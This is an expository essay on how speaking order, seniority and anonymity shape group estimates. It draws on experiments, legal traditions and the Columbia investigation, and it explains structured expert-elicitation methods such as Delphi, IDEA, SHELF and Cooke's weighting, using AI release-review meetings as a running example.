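They are only partly right to conclude that the effect comes from the structure of the discussion and not from the members' cognitive limitations. Members of the model group never ask how much of a colleague's statement reflects what they have already heard. In the cascade model, perfect reasoners who gave probabilities could correct for this, and the order then stopped mattering. The first-speaker effect therefore requires people to double-count, but not to be lazy, timid or biased towards anyone. This assumption is realistic, since Enke and Zimmermann found that many people double-count when their sources overlap.

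The model also assumes that people readily give way. *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, shows how much this matters. It extends the idea from numbers to preferences by simulating groups of 3 to 99 members, who each ranked three options and moved towards every ranking they heard. The paper measures how far the group's final ranking was from each member's original one, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Speaking first reduced this distance by an average of 21.7 percentage points, while being the member whose opinion the others weighted most heavily reduced it by only 2.4. Weight mattered more than order only in very small groups. In groups of three, the most heavily weighted member's original ranking was the closest to the outcome, or tied for closest, in 63.6% of simulations, compared with 54% for the first speaker's.

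The benefit of speaking early also shrank quickly down the order. In groups of 51, speaking first rather than last gave a member an advantage of 21.7 points, speaking second 10.5, third 4.8 and fourth 1.5. After that, a member's place in the order made no difference.

The average advantage of speaking first fell from 21.7 points to 4.7 when members gave their own view at least as much weight as anyone else's. Experiments on advice-taking suggest that people tend to favour their own views, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to real meetings. Rafiee Rad and colleagues doubt that changing the order in later rounds would help much, because everyone has already moved towards the first speaker by then. They expect splitting a large group into smaller ones to help more.

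Speaking late can also be an advantage if the same people meet often. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, simulated groups of three that held 100 discussions and adjusted how much they trusted each other after each one. Early speakers had more effect on the current discussion, but late speakers gained more trust over time, because the first estimate they announced already included what they had learned from the others and so tended to be more accurate than their private judgement. A company that rates its reviewers' track records by what they say in meetings would likewise credit late speakers for accuracy they gained from others.

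### Experiments on speaking order

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad searched for established empirical evidence of the effect they had modelled and found none. The closest research concerns "first advocacy", the advantage of being the first to propose a definite answer. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) describe two of the main studies in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*. In 1987, McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel found that the first solution anyone proposed predicted a group's decision better than the opinions members had given separately in a survey beforehand. This doesn't prove that the proposal caused the decision, because the person who proposed it may have already sensed what the group would accept.

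Weisband's 1992 study came closer to testing the cause, because it partly randomised who went first. The people who went first swayed the group when they stepped in after some general talk about the problem but before anyone had proposed a concrete decision. By then they had some idea of what the others thought. If this finding holds, an organisation that worries only about who opens the meeting should pay more attention to who names the first number.

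In the late 1980s, James Davis and colleagues polled mock jurors in different orders and found that a run of identical early votes could sway the jurors who voted next.

Some of the clearest numbers come from research on memory, though it concerns what people saw rather than what they recommend. In five experiments in New Zealand, 400 people watched a film in pairs, wearing glasses that showed each partner a slightly different version without their knowing it. One might see a man steal a wallet while the other saw him put it back. The partners then discussed the film and later took a memory test separately. When a detail from the other version came up in the discussion, people reported it as their own memory 47.7% of the time.

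For each detail, the person who spoke second was more likely to hear something misleading, because the first speaker had often settled the question already. But even among people who had heard a misleading detail, the odds of adopting it were 3.6 times as high for those who spoke second (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.9). For example, if 35% of first speakers who heard a misleading detail adopted it, about 66% of second speakers who heard one would do so.

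The experimenters did not decide who spoke first, but there is little evidence that first speakers resisted being misled because their memories were better or more confident. People who more often spoke first remembered undiscussed details no better than others, and in four of the five experiments they were no more confident. Speaking order also no longer predicted who was misled once the analysis controlled for whether the partners had agreed on the wrong answer during their discussion. Second speakers may therefore have gone wrong because they agreed at the time and then stuck to that answer. In separate research, Wright and Carlucci found that people watching a conversation rated the first speaker as more confident and accurate, even when the speakers had clearly not chosen the order.

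### A large trial that found no first-speaker effect

The best experiment on speaking order among experts making real decisions found no effect. Stelmakh and colleagues ran it in 2020 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where reviewers discuss each submitted paper online before the organisers accept or reject it. The trial covered 1,544 papers and 2,797 reviewers. All the papers were borderline and their reviewers disagreed, so an opening comment had a good chance of tipping the decision.

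The researchers divided the papers at random into two groups. For one group, the organisers emailed the reviewer with the most positive initial score to ask them to open the discussion, and later asked the most negative reviewer to contribute. For the other group, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers kept the mix of participants similar, so the groups differed mainly in who went first. The reviewers did not know they were part of an experiment.

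| | Most positive reviewer asked to open | Most negative reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Most positive reviewer did open | 53% | 9% |
| Most negative reviewer did open | 15% | 59% |
| Opener's average initial score (1–6) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Average final score, all reviewers | 3.47 | 3.48 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

Papers for which a positive reviewer was asked to open did slightly worse, whereas they would have done better if reviewers had followed the opener. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. Many reviewers ignored the request, which changed who opened in about 44% of cases, so the effect of actually having a positive opener could be larger than this range suggests. Dividing by 0.44 raises the upper limit to roughly 2 points. A large first-speaker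 effect in these discussions is therefore very unlikely.

One possible explanation is that every reviewer had already filed a written review and had a position to defend. Earlier work by Deutsch and Gerard partly supports this. They found that people who recorded their own judgement before hearing the others yielded much less, especially if they had made it public. But the ICML reviewers did change their minds, though not in the direction of whoever had spoken first. The spread of scores for each paper narrowed by about the same amount in both groups, and the openers themselves moved towards the average of the initial scores. Positive openers lowered their scores by an average of 0.10, and negative openers raised theirs by 0.20.

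This pattern fits a slightly different explanation. ICML reviewers could read each other's scores and reasons before anyone opened the discussion, so the opener was not really the first to speak. A cascade cannot start when people can see the evidence behind each verdict, and the weights in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model cannot halve when people hear each other's original estimates. McGuire's results are consistent with this explanation. Members of those groups had also given opinions beforehand, yet the first proposal still predicted the outcome best, so writing down a private judgement may do little for a group unless the others read it.

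Anonymity may also explain the result. The reviewers could not see each other's names, so nobody had to contradict a colleague in person or defer to a famous one. The written version of Asch's experiment suggests that this should reduce conformity. However, the area chairs who oversaw the discussions knew who the reviewers were, so reviewers could still worry about their reputations. The discussions were also written and spread over days, which gave people time to think before replying.

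The trial does not separate these explanations, because all the reviewers wrote their reviews before the discussion and all were anonymous to each other. Separating them would take a trial in which some groups began their discussion before anyone had filed a review, and others saw each other's names.

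## Whether the senior person should speak first or last

The ICML reviewers were anonymous, and none was another's boss. In the release meeting, the head of the group opened with 5%, so the engineer had to consider her career as well as the number. Institutions have long worried about this problem and have adopted opposite rules to address it.

### What different institutions chose

The Mishnah, a code of Jewish law compiled around the year 200, sets the order in which judges speak according to the type of case. In Herbert Danby's translation, *Tractate Sanhedrin* (1919), the court asks the eldest judge first in non-capital cases, but in capital cases it starts with "those sitting at the side", where the junior judges sat. Other rules also protected defendants in capital cases. Twenty-three judges heard the case instead of three, a conviction needed a majority of two while an acquittal needed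 only one, and a judge who had argued for acquittal could not switch to conviction.

Later commentators gave different reasons for letting the juniors begin. JTS's *Whose Opinion Is It Really?* quotes Maimonides, who thought that once the senior judge had spoken, the law would forbid the others to disagree. Israel Lifschitz thought they would be too embarrassed to disagree. An organisation can repeal a rule against contradicting its head, but that won't remove the embarrassment of doing so. Rabbis also disagreed about the biblical verse behind the practice. Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin.4.7* records one who took it to mean that judges should speak only before the greatest of them, and another who took it to mean only after.

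The rabbis also considered whether judges were independent. A rule in *Sanhedrin 36*, from the Babylonian Talmud, counts a master and his disciple as one vote in capital cases. Yet a rabbi called Rab had said that a master could teach a disciple the law and then judge alongside him. The Talmud explains that Rab meant disciples who needed his traditional teachings but not his reasoning. So two judges who share information can still count as two votes if they reason separately.

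American military law moved from junior-first voting to secret voting. The Articles of War of 1806, reproduced by Historic Fort Norfolk, told members of a court-martial to begin their votes "with the youngest in commission". Under the United States Code's *Voting and rulings*, members now vote by secret written ballot. The junior member counts the votes, and the president of the court checks the count. Until Congress amended the law in 2016, members still voted aloud on some disputed rulings, "beginning with the junior in rank". Because the secret ballot follows discussion, it cannot undo the influence of what a superior has already said.

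In the US Supreme Court's private conference, the chief justice speaks first, summarising each case, and the other justices follow in order of seniority (Supreme Court Historical Society, *Educational Resources*). *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) quotes a reference work according to which the justices once voted in the reverse order, with the most junior voting first, reportedly to protect new members from pressure. In more recent practice, each justice's opening comments indicate a vote, so the court seldom needs a separate one. A new justice has less to fear from disagreeing with the chief justice than a new engineer has from disagreeing with a manager, because justices hold office for life and the chief justice can neither dismiss nor promote them.

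The governor of the Bank of England usually speaks last when the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee say how they would set interest rates.

None of these institutions ran a trial comparing the two orders, so the rules reflect what people feared and are not evidence of which order works better.

### Why rank adds to order

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented case of senior views discouraging dissent. A piece of foam struck the shuttle's left wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members. During the flight, engineers assessing the strike wanted images of the wing. But managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance matter, and the chair of the mission management team stopped a request for images.

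The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report concluded that managers had discouraged dissent by stating conclusions in advance, based on their experience rather than solid data. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. One engineer drafted an email calling the decision not to seek images wrong and close to irresponsible, but he did not send it. Members of his team told investigators that they had expected peers and managers to ridicule them if they spoke up.

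The managers' opinion influenced the engineers' estimates and also stopped the group from collecting evidence that might have changed the managers' minds. Asking the managers to speak last in meetings would probably not have been enough, since the engineers already knew what the managers thought. The Board reconstructed a single disaster, so its report can't show how often engineers stay silent or what these engineers would have said under other rules.

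Economists have tried to explain why a sensible employee would keep quiet. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast considers a worker whose job is to find something out for a manager. The firm can't observe the truth, so it judges the worker's report by comparing it with what the manager found. This rewards effort, because a careful worker's findings tend to be close to a competent manager's. But if the worker has some idea of what the manager found, he can do better by shading his report towards it. Stronger incentives increase both effort and shading, so a firm that wants honest reports may prefer to tie pay less closely to performance.

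This problem is worst when the head speaks first. The engineer then no longer has to guess what the head thinks, and if the head will judge her by how well they agree, her best answer is 5%. Speaking last helps only to the extent that she can't guess the head's view.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that juniors may still go along with the senior person even if the company waits to see who was right before judging them. The experts in their model answer a yes-or-no question in turn, don't know how able they are, and care only about looking well informed. The truth comes out after the decision, and observers then update their opinion of each expert.

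Suppose a head who is right 80% of the time says that a system is safe, and an engineer who is right two times in three has evidence that it is unsafe. If safe and unsafe systems were equally likely beforehand, the system is 67% likely to be safe given both pieces of evidence. If the engineer says "unsafe", she will probably turn out to be wrong and look like a poor judge, so she says "safe". An expert in this model reports her evidence honestly only when it is strong enough to outweigh what the group already believes. People in an information cascade behave the same way, but they do so to be right rather than to look good.

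This difference in motive affects the choice of remedy. Asking for probabilities instead of verdicts would, in principle, prevent a cascade. But Ottaviani and Sørensen report that experts who are protecting their reputations send only two distinct messages, even in a version of the model with a continuous range of evidence and answers. The engineer could say 20%, but she gains nothing by being so precise. Ottaviani and Sørensen also suggest that junior members care more about their reputations than senior members near the end of their careers, and that more outside scrutiny of a committee might increase conformity.

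### Why the least expert should not always begin

Letting people speak in order of increasing expertise seems natural if juniors won't contradict an expert, but it can fail. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that juniors who agree with one another can silence someone more expert than any of them.

Their example has four experts, recast here as reviewers deciding whether a system is safe. Before anyone speaks, the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Everyone knows how reliable each reviewer is, and the strength of a reviewer's evidence is how many times more likely she is to be right than wrong.

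| Reviewer | How often her or his evidence is right | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 62.5% | 1.67 |
| Finn | 64.3% | 1.80 |
| Grace | 73.5% | 2.78 |
| Hugo | 83.3% | 5.00 |

When reviewers agree, we multiply the strengths of their evidence. Suppose that Eva, Finn and Grace have evidence that the system is unsafe, while Hugo, the senior reviewer, has evidence that it is safe. The case for "unsafe" has a strength of 1.67 × 1.80 × 2.78 = 8.33, against 5 for "safe". The system is therefore 62.5% likely to be unsafe, and the company should not release it.

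If the least expert reviewer speaks first, Eva and Finn both say "unsafe", and their evidence has a combined strength of 3. Grace's evidence has a strength of 2.78, so she would say "unsafe" whatever she had seen, and the others learn nothing from her answer. Hugo's evidence outweighs Eva's and Finn's combined, so he says "safe", and the company releases an unsafe system.

Moving Hugo ahead of Grace solves the problem. After he says "safe", the balance in favour of safety is only 5/3 = 1.67, which Grace's evidence can outweigh. She says "unsafe", everyone knows she means it, and the company holds the system back.

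Working through every combination of evidence gives these results:

| Procedure | How often the decision is right |
|---|---|
| Hugo speaks first | 83.3% |
| Least expert first, Hugo last | 83.3% |
| Eva, Finn, Hugo, Grace | 85.3% |
| All four answer privately | 85.3% |

Whether Hugo speaks first or last, the decision always matches his own evidence, so consulting the other three has no effect on it. The best order improves accuracy by only two percentage points because he is so much more reliable than the others.

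Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest an improved rule. The group starts with the least expert member and works upwards, but skips anyone who might have to go along with the earlier speakers. If only one person is skipped, that person can speak last and the group loses nothing. The rule fails in many larger groups. If five reviewers are about equally good and the first two agree, the other three will go along with them regardless of their own information, as in a cascade, and no speaking order can prevent this.

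The model's results are clearer when the most expert person speaks first. If her evidence outweighs everyone else's combined, the order doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, nobody after her will dare to disagree, and the group will sometimes make a mistake that its members had the evidence to avoid. When the group starts out evenly balanced, as in this example, collecting answers privately works at least as well as any speaking order.

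Real reviewers can show each other test results, and they usually care about the decision as well as their reputations. Ottaviani and Sørensen accept that people who share the decision-maker's goals and care only about the outcome would tell the truth. The model is therefore more useful for showing how a seniority rule can fail than for predicting how often it will.

### Experiments on leaders and status

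In a 1991 field experiment, Anderson and Balzer found that problem-solving groups came up with more alternatives when their leaders held back their own views at first, though having more alternatives doesn't guarantee a better choice.

*The Equalization Phenomenon* (Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna, 1991) compared decisions that groups made face to face with decisions they made by email. Each group had one high-status member and three low-status members. Face to face, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to propose a decision, and first proposals had more influence than later ones. These inequalities were greatest when the high-status member's expertise was relevant to the task. By email, members of both ranks made first proposals, and influence was more equal.

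Some of a senior person's influence may therefore come from naming an answer before anyone else does, and a rule about speaking order could remove that part. But the members chose when to make a proposal, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of going first. It also doesn't show that equal influence led to better decisions, and equal influence might not improve them when the senior member has relevant expertise.

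Even the label of leader can give someone too much influence. In *The Strength of Weak Leaders*, Buechel, Klößner and colleagues (2018) put 176 people in teams of four and asked them factual questions, such as the share of water in certain vegetables. Everyone answered each question six times and earned more for accurate answers. Between rounds, the leader saw everyone's answers, while the other three saw only the leader's and their own. The experimenters chose some leaders at random, some for their accuracy on a similar question and some for their confidence, and told the teams which method they had used.

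Teams led by their most accurate member did no better than teams with randomly chosen leaders, and teams led by their most confident member may have done worse. Buechel and colleagues attributed this to how people responded when told that their leader had been the most accurate or the most confident. They gave the leader's answers more weight and their own too little. The leaders had little authority, so the result suggests that a title can distort a group's judgement even when nobody fears the person who holds it.

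People seem to understand some of this when they watch others. In *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025) described a team of five choosing between a yellow and a blue model aeroplane. One member privately preferred yellow and the other four blue. The member who preferred yellow voted first and aloud. Participants predicted what the others would think and say.

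| Participants' predictions | First speaker "very popular" | First speaker unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one vote switches to yellow | 88 of 118 (75%) | 46 of 120 (38%) |
| All four votes switch to yellow | 52 of 118 (44%) | 19 of 120 (16%) |

In both conditions, roughly three-quarters of participants thought that all four would still privately prefer blue. They expected a popular first speaker to change what people said much more than what they believed. When the dissenter spoke last, 218 of 241 participants expected the team to settle on blue, and the dissenter's popularity did not affect how much participants trusted that choice.

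Another experiment put participants in the position of someone reading the minutes. They saw five votes for yellow but nothing about the voters' private beliefs. On a scale that ran about ten points either side of neutral, they favoured yellow by 3.7 points on average when the first speaker was unnamed and by 2.4 when the first speaker was popular. They discounted the agreement when they had a social reason to doubt it, but still mostly believed it.

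The predictions are about cartoon characters, and popularity is not the same as rank. The experiments show how observers expect a high-status first speaker to affect a group, but real groups may behave differently.

### A worked example

The harm from letting the senior person speak first depends on how good her judgement is and how far the others move towards it. Suppose five judges make estimates with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If none of them influences the others, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points.

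Now suppose the senior judge speaks first and the other four each move 40% of the way to her estimate. Each of their statements is 60% their own estimate and 40% hers. In the average of all five statements, her estimate has a weight of (1 + 4 × 0.4)/5 = 0.52, and each of the others has a weight of 0.6/5 = 0.12.

Error of the average = √(4 × 0.12² × 10² + 0.52² × 10²) ≈ 5.7

The group has lost accuracy, and the five now count as about three independent judges.

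If the senior judge's error is only 5 points, the result reverses. The plain average of five uninfluenced estimates has an error of 4.1 points, and letting her speak first reduces this to 3.5. Speaking first helps the group whenever her error is below about 6.7 points, or two-thirds of everyone else's.

The group can get the same benefit without letting her speak first if all five record their views before anyone speaks and whoever combines them gives her estimate more weight. The best weights are inversely proportional to the square of each judge's error. With an error half as large as the others', she gets four times the weight of each, so her estimate counts for half the total and each of the others counts for an eighth.

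Error of the average = √(4 × 0.125² × 10² + 0.5² × 5²) ≈ 3.5

| Senior judge's error | All record first, equal weights | Senior judge speaks first | All record first, senior judge gets half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 5 points | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Recording the views first does not protect a group that picks the wrong weights, as the 5.6 shows. But if the senior judge speaks last, the group can still compare both weightings and change its mind.

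Speaking first worked well in this example partly by luck, since the others moved almost exactly the ideal 37.5% of the way. Had they moved 80%, the error would have been 4.3 points, worse than that of a plain average that ignored her expertise. Buechel and colleagues' experiment with teams suggests that this could easily happen when an organisation advertises how good its leader is.

The group should choose the weights before seeing the estimates, and base them on past accuracy where it has a record. If the senior judge chooses them afterwards, she can give herself whatever weight produces the answer she wanted. The arithmetic is the same if the more accurate judge is an AI adviser.

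### The case for speaking first

Some decisions are too urgent to wait for five people to write down their views. If a deployed system is causing harm, a competent head should immediately say what to do, and the group can review the decision afterwards. Speaking first also makes sense when the head has already decided and is only telling people. Asking for opinions that can't change the decision wastes time, and staff who notice may be less honest when the head does want their views.

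A group also needs direction, because members who begin without guidance may answer different questions. One may assess whether the system is safe for all users, and another whether it is safe for a limited trial. The head can provide this direction without giving a verdict by defining the question, setting the deadline and describing the evidence. The chief justice's summary of a case is separate from the chief justice's opinion of it, even if one speech contains both. An opening summary can still bias the discussion through what it includes, so someone else could prepare it if the head has strong views.

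The most serious argument for having the senior person speak first is expertise. Ottaviani and Sørensen found situations where hearing from an expert first brings out information that private answers would miss. Suppose everyone starts out 70% confident that a system is safe, and the head is right 80% of the time and the engineer 65%. If they answer privately, the engineer says "safe" whatever her evidence shows, because even evidence of danger would leave her 56% confident that the system is safe.

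If the head speaks first and says "unsafe", the probability that the system is safe falls to 37%. The engineer's evidence could then move it to either side of 50%, up to 52% if reassuring or down to 24% if worrying. Either verdict is now respectable, so she reports what she found. This works because the head went against what everyone expected. A head who says "safe" in the same meeting gets no useful answer from her. If the engineer could show her test results instead of giving a verdict, the group would not need the head to go first.

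A group can also learn more from dissent when it comes after someone else's opinion. In another version of the model, two experts have equal reputations but each knows privately whether she is good or mediocre. If they answer at the same time and disagree, their answers cancel out, so the second expert never improves the decision. If they speak in turn, a mediocre second expert sometimes agrees just to be safe, while a good one always reports her own evidence. A second speaker who disagrees is therefore more likely to be good, and the decision-maker can give her opinion more weight.

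Speaking first helps a head learn from dissent only if the good expert is willing to contradict her. In the model, the expert is willing because observers eventually learn the truth and reward her for being right. But the Columbia engineers expected ridicule, and some of them kept quiet. A head who wants to speak first for this reason needs evidence that people in the group do contradict her, and records of past meetings are a better source than her own impression.

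## Methods for collecting judgements before people hear each other

Whatever the speaking order, somebody speaks first. A group can avoid this by having everyone answer before anyone hears an answer, and researchers have built methods on that idea since the 1950s. The methods differ mainly in what members learn about each other's answers afterwards and in how they combine the answers. None of them can undo the influence of what members already had in common, such as their training.

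### Secret ballots, nominal groups and Delphi

In the simplest method, everyone writes down an answer at the same time and hands it to someone outside the group. There is no speaking order and no first number to copy, unless the question itself contains one. Rank still affects the answers if the forms carry names and the head of the group will read them, which is the reason for a secret ballot. But a ballot collects numbers without the reasons for them. In a group of five, if only the engineer knows about a failed test, her estimate counts the same as everyone else's and the others never hear about the test.

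The nominal group technique, which Van de Ven and Delbecq developed in the early 1970s, combines private judgements with open discussion. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) describes its use for numerical estimates, in which members write their estimates alone, discuss them freely in person, and then separate again to write final estimates. Order and rank can't affect the initial estimates, but both can affect the discussion, where everyone can see who is talking, though a junior member can still keep her final estimate private.

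In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation, members never meet. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the estimates and comments, and they answer again, for two or more rounds. The head's 5% reaches the others as one unsigned estimate among several. However, everyone sees the same group median in the summary, say 7%, and it may pull them all the same way. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, cite reviews in which Delphi answers converged over the rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate. They also cite evidence that the feedback needs to include people's reasons to improve the estimates.

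### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of Australian government requests for better decisions about biosecurity. Groups have since used it to forecast political events and, in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, to judge whether research findings would replicate.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. A facilitator explains the questions and asks the members not to discuss them with each other yet, though they may consult anyone else. Each member then answers privately. The facilitator circulates a graph of all the answers under codenames and leads a discussion of why they differ, to clear up misreadings and share evidence rather than to reach agreement. Everyone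 then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst averages these second estimates.

Hanea and colleagues concede that members can't always stay anonymous, because someone who defends an estimate in discussion may reveal that it is hers. They rely on the strictly anonymous second estimate to limit the damage.

The order of the questions is itself a safeguard. When the group is estimating a probability, the facilitator asks for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and only then the best guess. People therefore have to think about evidence on both sides before they have a best guess to anchor on. When the group is estimating a quantity, members also say how confident they are that the truth lies in their range. The analyst then converts every range to the same level of confidence, usually 80% or 90%:

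Lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

Upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the person's stated confidence and S is the common confidence level. If someone's best guess is 20 security incidents and she is 60% confident that the number will be between 10 and 40, her 80% range is about 7 to 47. She can change it in the next round if it doesn't match her view.

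The guide also advises holding back background data until after the private estimates, since people may anchor on it. This reduces a source of shared error that a ballot does not address.

### A worked round

The release meeting tried to estimate the chance that a system was "unsafe", but nobody could check such an estimate. A question for IDEA needs a deadline and a test. For example, what is the probability that, within 90 days of release, someone outside the company will publish a method for making the system write working malware?

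Five invented reviewers answer under codenames. Ash is the head of the group, and Birch is the engineer.

| Reviewer | Round 1: lowest, highest | Round 1: best guess | Round 2: lowest, highest | Round 2: best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2%, 10% | 5% | 4%, 20% | 10% |
| Birch | 10%, 35% | 20% | 10%, 35% | 20% |
| Cedar | 5%, 20% | 10% | 5%, 20% | 10% |
| Elm | 40%, 80% | 60% | 8%, 40% | 20% |
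| Oak | 8%, 25% | 15% | 8%, 25% | 15% |
| Mean | 13%, 34% | 22% | 7%, 28% | 15% |

After the first round, the facilitator asks what could make the figure as high as 60% or as low as 5%. It turns out that Elm was counting any harmful answer, not only working malware. Birch says that outsiders published such a method for one of the company's five earlier systems, and Ash had not known this. Ash mentions a new filter, but Birch had already allowed for it.

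Elm's correction lowers the group's mean by 8 points, and Ash's change raises it by 1. The other three have heard nothing that changes their minds, so they repeat their estimates. In the original meeting, the minutes listed 5% from the head and 8% from the engineer. Here the record shows that the engineer estimated 20% throughout and that the head moved towards her estimate.

### SHELF, the classical model and mediating assessments

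The Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, also begins with private judgements. The experts first read a common dossier of evidence. Each then privately describes a range of possible values and how likely they are, and a facilitator shows everyone the results. After a discussion, the group agrees on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks what an impartial observer would believe after listening to them all, so the experts can agree without giving up their own opinions. But they still negotiate the answer face to face, so a senior person's view can prevail because of their rank.

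Roger Cooke's classical model combines experts' judgements without requiring them to agree. The experts usually answer separately, in interviews or after a briefing, which prevents speaking order, rank or a colleague's first number from influencing them. They also answer test questions from their field, and the analyst gives more weight to those who do well. These questions can expose overconfidence shared by a whole profession.

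Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol in 2019 for large one-off decisions such as acquisitions. The group first lists the separate questions the decision depends on. For the release of an AI system, these might be how well the system can write malware, how easily outsiders can get round its safeguards, and how quickly the company could withdraw it. Different people gather the facts on each question, ideally without knowing what the others have found. In the meeting, members take one question at a time, rate it privately, discuss it, and rate it again. They discuss the decision as a whole only after they have finished the list.

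While the other methods mostly keep one person's answer from affecting another's, mediating assessments also keep a person's answer to one question from affecting her answer to the next. A reviewer who has already decided that a system is safe tends to find its safeguards strong and its malware weak. The evidence for this method comes mostly from research on structured job interviews, in which interviewers score each quality separately before forming an overall view.

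| Method | Speaking order | Rank and identity | Shared first number | Common briefing and wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot before discussion | Removed | Removed | Removed | Left |
| Nominal group technique | Removed from initial answers | Return in the discussion | Removed from initial answers | Discussion can expose misreadings |
| Delphi | Removed | Removed | The group summary can become one | Comments can expose misreadings |
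| IDEA | Removed from initial answers | Reduced by codenames and private final answers | The group's results can become one | Briefing data comes later, and discussion can expose misreadings |
| SHELF | Removed from initial answers | Return when the group has to agree | Removed from initial answers | Common dossier, but discussion can expose misreadings |
| Classical model | Removed if experts answer separately | Removed if experts answer separately | Removed if experts answer separately | Left, though test questions can expose overconfidence |
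| Mediating assessments | Removed from initial ratings | Return in the discussion | Removed from initial ratings | Different people can study different questions |

### Combining the answers

The mean uses everyone's number, so one extreme answer can badly distort it. In an example from the IDEA guide, experts estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count per survey tow on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one estimated 0.5 or less, but the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

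In the malware example, the median is 15% in both rounds, so using it would have kept Elm's misreading from affecting the result. But if Elm had said 60% because of a security leak that nobody else knew about, the median would not have reflected that either. Hemming and colleagues prefer to discuss outliers and remove only those that are clearly impossible. The median is safer when nobody will be able to ask about the reasons for an outlier.

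Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can give a misleading result. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range, though both experts would consider it very unlikely. Fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and averaging the distributions instead gives a result that covers both ranges and shows that the experts disagree.

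Combining the experts' distributions also improves single-number estimates. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to the true answer, 200. Across 570 such questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights. The IDEA guide still recommends averaging the ends of the experts' ranges because it is quick and participants understand it. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* calls the evidence mixed and accepts the simpler method where ease of use matters. For a yes-or-no question like the one about malware, the best guesses are already probabilities, so the analyst can average them.

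### Weights from test questions

Cooke's method needs about ten test questions whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst does, or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a low value, a median and a high value. She chooses them so that she thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high value. If she judges her own uncertainty well, 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value.

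The analyst compares this pattern with what happened by calculating

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the expected share of true answers in each of the four regions and sᵢ is the actual share. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts the result into a probability. This is the expert's statistical accuracy, or roughly the chance that someone with well-judged ranges would do at least this badly through bad luck.

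| Ten test questions | Below the range | Low value to median | Median to high value | Above the range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Ivy | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Jack | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The analyst multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if Jack's information score is three times Ivy's, she gets more than 100 times his weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight at all.

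Scores as poor as Jack's are common. By the usual 5% standard, about three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data gave ranges that were clearly wrong. The weighting can therefore leave one expert with all the weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives results for 33 professional studies, and the most widely used version of the method did this in 12 of them. Averaging then cannot cancel out individual errors, so the gain in quality has to make up for that.

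### Whether the weights work on new questions

Weights based on a set of test questions will look good on those same questions, so Colson and Cooke calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted panel did better than an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later found the same in 42 of 49 studies.

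Both the score in this test and the weights combine statistical accuracy with narrowness. On new questions, the weighted panels were slightly worse than the equally weighted ones on statistical accuracy (0.43 against 0.54, where a perfect assessor would average 0.5). They scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower. A group that mainly fears missing a disaster may not want to give up even this little accuracy for narrower ranges. But there is also evidence that the weights improve single estimates. Colson and Cooke cite work by Eggstaff and colleagues that tested panels on questions not used to set the weights. The weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's in 74% of predictions.

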